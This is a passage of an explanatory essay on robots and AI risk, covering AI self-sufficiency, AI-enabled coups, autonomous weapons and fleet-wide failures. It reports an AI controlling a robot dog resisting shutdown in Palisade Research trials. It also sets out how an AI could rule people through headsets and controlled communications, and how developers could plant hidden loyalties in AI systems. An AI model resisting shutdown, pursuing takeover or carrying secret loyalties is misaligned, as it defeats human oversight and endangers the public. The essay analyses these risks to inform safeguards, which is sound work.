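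*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, includes a similar robot economy. As its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, described it in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, a company with superintelligent AI buys or partners with car factories and hires millions of people in special economic zones. The AI coaches them by phone while they build robots, mining machines and machine tools. Kokotajlo thinks a robot economy could in principle double every few weeks, because grass does. Grass shows that physics allows growth that fast, but a robot economy would also have to build chip factories, which grass doesn't need.

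The forecasts behind the scenario have since moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median forecast for superintelligence was 2027 when the scenario came out and 2029 by September 2025. In 2026 the AI Futures Project moved his median for the automated coder, a less demanding milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has reached that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Neither forecast is about robots, but the scenario's robot economy starts only after superintelligence arrives.

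### Cotra and Lee on when AI could do without people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls AI self-sufficient if it has enough physical infrastructure to maintain itself and grow with no human labour. To pass this test, AI systems and their robots would have to be able to keep the power on, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build places to put them if everyone suddenly died. Even a very capable AI could fail, because if people were still running the power stations when they died, it might lose power before it could build replacements.

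She thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. In their Asterisk debate, Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Part of the disagreement is about whether robots are held back mainly by their software or their hardware. Cotra suspects it is software, and if she is right, better software could make existing humanoids useful almost at once. Lee thinks the hands are also far behind, for reasons close to Rodney Brooks's.

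Some evidence supports Cotra's side. Epoch AI found that in August 2025 the largest models for robotic manipulation were trained with about 1% of the computation used for the largest AI models. The companies behind many of the best robot models could afford far more, so they probably lack something else, most likely data on physical movement. If they got that data, they could scale up quickly. But Epoch AI also names hardware as a possible constraint, and more computation would not fix a poorly built robotic hand. Better chatbots may not help much either. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), robot makers typically use small vision-language models that already understand commands and recognise objects well enough, so a new frontier model usually doesn't make their robots better.

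Lee's stronger argument is that robots need repair, while a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is useless to most businesses, however dexterous it is. Wear also matters for the industrial explosion, but the payback estimate leaves it out. If a population of robots takes a year to build an equal number of new ones, but the average robot lasts only a year, all the new robots replace old ones and the population never grows.

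Lee illustrates how long such problems take with the company Starship, whose delivery robots were already bringing students lunch at George Mason University six years before the debate. The robots are simple boxes on wheels and worked well, but they still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that maintenance costs and thin profit margins are the reason. Chip-making is much more profitable than delivering lunch, though, so the example is weaker evidence about the industries an AI would need most.

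They also disagree about the last 1% of tasks. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because that costs less than building a robot that can do everything. The remaining tasks are scattered across the world, such as work at a particular mine in Chile or crawling under a building to connect a cable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these tasks together, much as language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and write code at around the same time.

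Unwritten know-how may be harder still. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her first reply depends on the AI learning while the experts are still at work, so an AI that killed or alienated them too early would lose what they knew.

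### How many people an AI still needs

The number of people an AI needs before it becomes fully independent may matter more than full independence itself. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, but nobody has counted. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries would have to keep much of the world economy going and much of the population cooperative. If it needed only a thousand, it might manage with people who were bribed, coerced or willing, and it could house them in one guarded compound. Lee doubts that the number will fall that low before robots can do everything, because the remaining jobs are so spread out.

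If AI can direct anyone through a headset, it can replace any worker who refuses. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, if people tolerated it.

The speed of the buildup determines how long people keep this leverage. If one robot could replace one worker, the 51 million robots in the earlier illustration would be roughly enough to replace everyone AI needs today. Reaching that number took between two and 21 years, depending on the assumptions. Over 21 years, people would have many chances to refuse to build the next factory, but in two they might barely have time to notice that the AI was hostile and agree on what to do.

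### Ruling people it still needs

Cotra argues that AI would have to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, or it would die too. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that AI could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research, credits her with a broader claim, that self-sufficiency is "a prerequisite for any durable AI takeover."

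Even the claim about extinction assumes that the AI wants to survive and understands what it depends on. A reckless AI, or one whose goals did not require its survival, could release a deadly pathogen even if that left nobody to run the power stations it needs.

Human rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled, yet some dynasties lasted for centuries. An AI that took over could pay its workers well, control their food and electricity, and watch each of them through the headset that gave them instructions. Many workers would have to stop together to achieve much, and an AI that controlled their communications could make that very hard to arrange.

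Without robots, though, the AI would also need human police and soldiers, who could change sides. This would make its rule less secure than if machines enforced it, so it would have a strong reason to make its subjects build robots. A takeover could therefore happen well before the AI became self-sufficient, and could be hardest to reverse afterward.

This makes it especially useful to ask, as Coefficient Giving does, whether people could deliberately make AI more reliant on them. Coefficient Giving also asks how monitoring and shutdown would work for AI with a body, and whether regulation or supply chains could delay robots in critical industries even after the technology was ready. The obvious places to start strengthening AI's reliance on people are chip factories and power grids, where a fairly small number of people do work that AI still needs. But Cotra's forecast assumes that companies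 will race to automate this kind of work because it is profitable. Keeping people in these jobs would cost money, and it would protect nobody unless the workers could tell when to stop working.

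## Who commands armed and widely deployed robots

Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, which has defeated attempts to seize power. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to reverse Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even a dictator needs thousands of people to guard buildings, arrest opponents and, if necessary, shoot. If robots did this work, a ruler would no longer need those people to obey.

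In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes power by using AI to do the work that once needed many supporters. The AI does not need goals of its own. Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could make such coups possible even in established democracies.

### Loyal machines

A leader could openly ask for robots that obey him, and the request would sound reasonable because heads of state often command the armed forces. If designers trained the robots to follow both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority, the robots might carry out an illegal order. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson said that current US law might even allow robots that simply follow the president's instructions.

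Developers could also build a hidden loyalty into AI systems. The head of an AI company might order its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass this loyalty on to its successors, and one of them might eventually design or run military machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think this would be very hard to do unnoticed with today's models. It would be easier if AI replaced the employees who might notice, or if the company's AI became much more capable than the auditors' tools. Davidson also points out that an army would use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and passing a loyalty on to all of them might be too difficult.

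A few executives or officials might have far better AI than everyone else. That AI would help them with political strategy even if no robots existed, but it could also give them an army. They might use it to design and build new autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack. Or they might hack the robots the state had already deployed, disabling some and taking control of others. If one company's AI had designed most of those robots, a few shared flaws might be enough to do this.

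Building an army in secret still faces some of the obstacles that Timothy B. Lee raised. Automation removes the workers who might talk, but deliveries and electricity use could still expose the project. The scenario that Davidson and his co-authors describe in most detail avoids much of this problem. A company legally builds a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots, and its chief executive switches them to making small armed drones only when the government tries to break the company up.

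### Why a few battalions can be enough

A coup doesn't require control of a whole army. Past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson explains this using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, and they want to end up on the winning side, so the plotters capture a radio station and some important buildings and announce that they have won. If nobody contradicts them, each unit assumes that the others have accepted the new government, and soldiers may do nothing even if most of them prefer the old one.

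Davidson thinks that 10% of a robot army could be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Designing robots to stand still whenever the law is unclear is therefore dangerous, even though it seems cautious, because those robots wouldn't stop any that kept acting. However, human soldiers might be more willing to fire on machines than on their comrades, so a robot coup could meet more resistance than Singh's theory suggests.

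When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10%, which he called "very made up", and gave no time period. He pictured perhaps two doubtful steps, such as a leader deciding to do something so extreme and the technical plan working. Each had a 40% chance, for a combined chance of 16%. He then wondered whether the number should be higher, because either a company or a president might try. If each had an independent 16% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 29% (1 − 0.84²). The estimate is mostly evidence that someone who has studied the subject closely does not consider the risk negligible.

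### Splitting the command

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to divide command so that nobody can direct enough military robots to stage a coup. They also want armies to buy AI from several independent companies, and developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to insert hidden loyalties. Outside auditors would check for these loyalties, and security measures would protect the training process from the developer's own executives. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while another company's AI could shut it down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both.

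These safeguards have drawbacks. An army that needs several officers to approve each order may react too slowly in a war. A second AI that can shut down every robot would be a valuable target for enemy hackers. Laws are often least clear during the crises in which robots would have to apply them, and a ruler who controls the legislature can rewrite them.

Filan also worries about robots that enforce the law too well, since the United States began with an illegal rebellion. Davidson concedes he has not thought enough about this. If California tried to secede, an automated army would support one side or the other, and its designers would have helped choose that side years earlier, perhaps without realising it.

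A leader might also remove the safeguards while seeking power. Davidson and his co-authors reply that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone because, for example, a government cannot unilaterally change a supplier's terms of service.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A dispute in early 2026 tested that reply. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued the government. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order and said it contained similar limits.

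So although the government could not rewrite the contract, it could drop the supplier, punish it and turn to a competitor. Terms of service protect against a coup only if other suppliers insist on similar terms, or if courts and legislators protect a company that refuses.

Pentagon officials said that the law and military policy already limited these uses, and that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. They were not demanding robots that would obey one man. Their argument is serious, because an unelected chief executive who can disable an army's software also has a kind of military power.

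Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not oppose all autonomous weapons either. His objection during the dispute was that current AI is too unreliable to use force without human supervision. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he accepts that such weapons could help democracies defend themselves. But he warns that millions of armed drones directed by powerful AI could form an unbeatable army, and that very few people might need to agree before it attacked. More reliable AI would resolve his objection from the dispute but increase this danger, because a reliable army is more useful to someone trying to seize power.

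### Musk's "robot army"

Near the end of a Tesla earnings call in October 2025, Elon Musk raised the question of command while defending a pay plan that would increase his voting power. The plan was worth up to $1 trillion in shares, and two firms that advise investors had urged them to reject it. Musk asked, "do I have at least a strong influence over that robot army?" (Fore, *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package*, 2025). Fore says the plan could raise his stake from 13% to nearly 29%, while figures from Gizmodo imply about 25% of the votes. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025), he wanted enough votes for a strong influence, but not so many that shareholders couldn't fire him "if I go insane".

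The "army" is Optimus, a humanoid that Tesla intends for housework and factory jobs, and nothing in these remarks suggests that Musk meant to arm it. Electrek (2025), a news site that often criticises him, thought he was backing away from his words when he said he wanted "not control but a strong influence".

Musk's earlier safety argument relied more on other people having power over him. In 2022, according to Dawn's *No Terminator*, he promised that Optimus would have a stop button nobody could tamper with, so that Tesla would not "go down the Terminator path". He added that shareholders would hold the company to account, and that it was "very important that I can't just do what I want".

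The shareholders approved the pay plan in November 2025. At the same meeting, Musk suggested letting criminals out of prison and having a robot follow each of them to prevent new crimes (Electrek, 2025). The robots would be doing police work, even if they were unarmed. In September 2026, the US financial regulator cleared a Tesla programme that automatically votes small investors' shares with the board (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*). The programme further weakens the check Musk had praised.

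Even a strong shareholder vote would be a poor way to control robots, because shareholders usually choose directors once a year, while a company can send new software to its machines in an afternoon. Control depends more on who can approve an update, whether one person can do it alone, and whether the robots' owners can refuse it. For now, Tesla's production of useful humanoid robots at scale is still a plan. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Musk expects to make a useful Optimus at scale around the end of 2027.

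### Killing without more soldiers

Campaigners against autonomous weapons see a danger of catastrophe even if no government falls. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has worked with the Future of Life Institute on the issue, argues that such weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because nobody has to supervise each one. An attacker could kill a hundred times as many people mainly by adding drones, without the many more soldiers that rifles would require. Unlike a nuclear bomb, a swarm could also target people of a certain age or ethnic group without destroying the city.

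Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 supports this argument but also shows its limits. Ukraine smuggled 117 drones close to the bases in lorries, and President Zelensky said each drone had its own operator. Autonomous drones could have made most of those operators unnecessary. But the operation took more than eighteen months to prepare, and people had to obtain the drones, hide them and drive them across Russia. A swarm of a million drones would take far more of this human work until robots could do it too. Defenders can also use nets, jamming and their own drones, though a surprise attack on civilians would meet few of these defences.

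Armies have good reasons to want autonomous weapons. Jamming is a constant problem for drones in Ukraine, and a drone that recognises its target can keep flying after losing its radio link. Ships already rely on automatic guns against missiles that arrive too fast for a person to react. A country with fewer soldiers than its attacker can partly make up the difference with machines, and it loses fewer people when machines go first. A ban that only democracies obeyed could make conquest easier. But none of these reasons requires giving one person command of the machines, and some of these weapons, such as ships' missile defence guns, would be of little use for occupying a capital.

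### The treaty talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for thirteen years. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty, but the talks broke down on 21 November. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the Guardian, reports that more than 100 states had pushed for new law, but Russia objected and the convention works by consensus. The parties agreed only to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may contain no legal obligations. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) adds that the United States and Israel also opposed a binding treaty, and that the new deadline is 2028.

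The supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did to ban landmines in 1997. Such a treaty might shame other countries into restraint, but it would not bind the armies most likely to build large swarms.

Even a treaty under this convention might do little about coups. The convention covers wars, including civil wars, but by default it excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A government that sent robots against protesters could fall outside its rules. Preventing such use would depend on national law and on who in the country could enforce it.

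### What the robot makers promised

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised in an open letter not to weaponize their general-purpose robots that can move about freely, or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also said they would review customers' plans where possible. In 2021, the art collective MSCHF had already mounted a paintball gun on one of Boston Dynamics' Spot robot dogs and let people fire it over the internet.

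The companies said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. Their pledge does not cover purpose-built weapons, or unarmed robots that watch or carry things for police and soldiers. It also does not bind companies that never signed, such as Ghost Robotics, whose robot dog had appeared at a military trade show with a rifle on its back a year before the pledge. Critics pointed out that the pledge was voluntary and that no outside body would enforce it.

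Buyers have since shown how easily they can get around this promise. In 2023, US Marines tested a rocket launcher on a robot dog that appeared to be made by Unitree. In 2024, Chinese soldiers exercising in Cambodia displayed rifle-carrying robot dogs that also looked like Unitree's, though the company said it did not sell to the military. A maker can keep its promise and still lose control of a robot after selling it. The American start-up Foundation openly develops humanoids for military use.

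The pledge may still make it harder for a signatory to change its mind quietly, and employees can cite it if their managers go back on it. But it bans only weapons, so unarmed robots could still help a coup by blocking roads, guarding prisoners and keeping the power on through a general strike.

### Robots under the wrong command, or none

So far the danger has come from people with some authority over the machines, but outsiders might also take command. Security researchers have got AI-controlled robots to accept harmful instructions, and have found a flaw that could let one hijacked robot infect others nearby. A robot might also disobey its rightful commander. Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that an AI controlling a robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

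Small demonstrations like these can prove that a behavior is possible, and they show that a weakness in a language model does not disappear when the model controls a machine. They are much weaker evidence of how often the behavior would occur in ordinary use. With 3 cases in 10, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and a different robot or instruction could change it entirely. Resisting shutdown during one task also does not show that an AI has a lasting wish to survive, let alone a plan to take power.

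The maker of a single small robot can fairly easily fit a switch that cuts the power without going through the AI. But cutting the power may itself hurt someone, as with humanoids that have to balance, and a person has to be close enough to reach the switch.

### When the whole fleet fails

Suppose a city has 10,000 robots, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a dangerous fault on a given day. About ten will fail each day, and repair crews can plan for that. Now suppose all of them receive the same software update every day, and each update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the fault in all of them together. The average is still ten failures a day, but all 10,000 robots fail on the same day, about once every three years. Testing one robot at a time would reveal little about this difference.

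Ordinary computers have already failed this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. The company withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. With robots, some of the damage would be permanent, because restoring the software would not bring back people the robots had crushed. Robots that might have helped with the rescue could also have the same fault.

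Stopping every machine is not always safe either. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. The cars could cross such junctions, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Stopping was sensible for each car individually but bad for the city's traffic. Stopping robots that lift hospital patients or run a power station would be more dangerous.

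Operators can reduce these risks by sending updates to a few machines first, keeping older versions ready and using more than one supplier. Varied software also makes it harder for a plotter or a hostile AI to take over every robot at once. But it costs more, and companies that compete on price will be tempted to run everything on a single system.

Researchers disagree about how far this danger extends. Convergent Robotics and the Physical AI Safety Institute, two new groups concerned with physical AI, see existential risks from embodied AI, meaning risks of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Others see serious but limited harm. Perlo and colleagues, for example, mainly discuss injuries, malicious use, surveillance and economic disruption. Laws and testing could reduce these harms even without a theory of AI takeover.

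The bounded view fits today's robots better. People still charge and repair them, so even a fleet-wide failure would end as the robots lost power or broke down. But a hostile AI in command of the fleet could keep the robots working, choose when to strike and protect its own power supply. The existential view therefore depends on robots becoming numerous and capable enough to maintain themselves, and on some person or AI being able to command most of them at once. Robot makers are working hard to meet the first condition. The second depends much more on how governments and companies arrange command, which they could change before such robots arrive.
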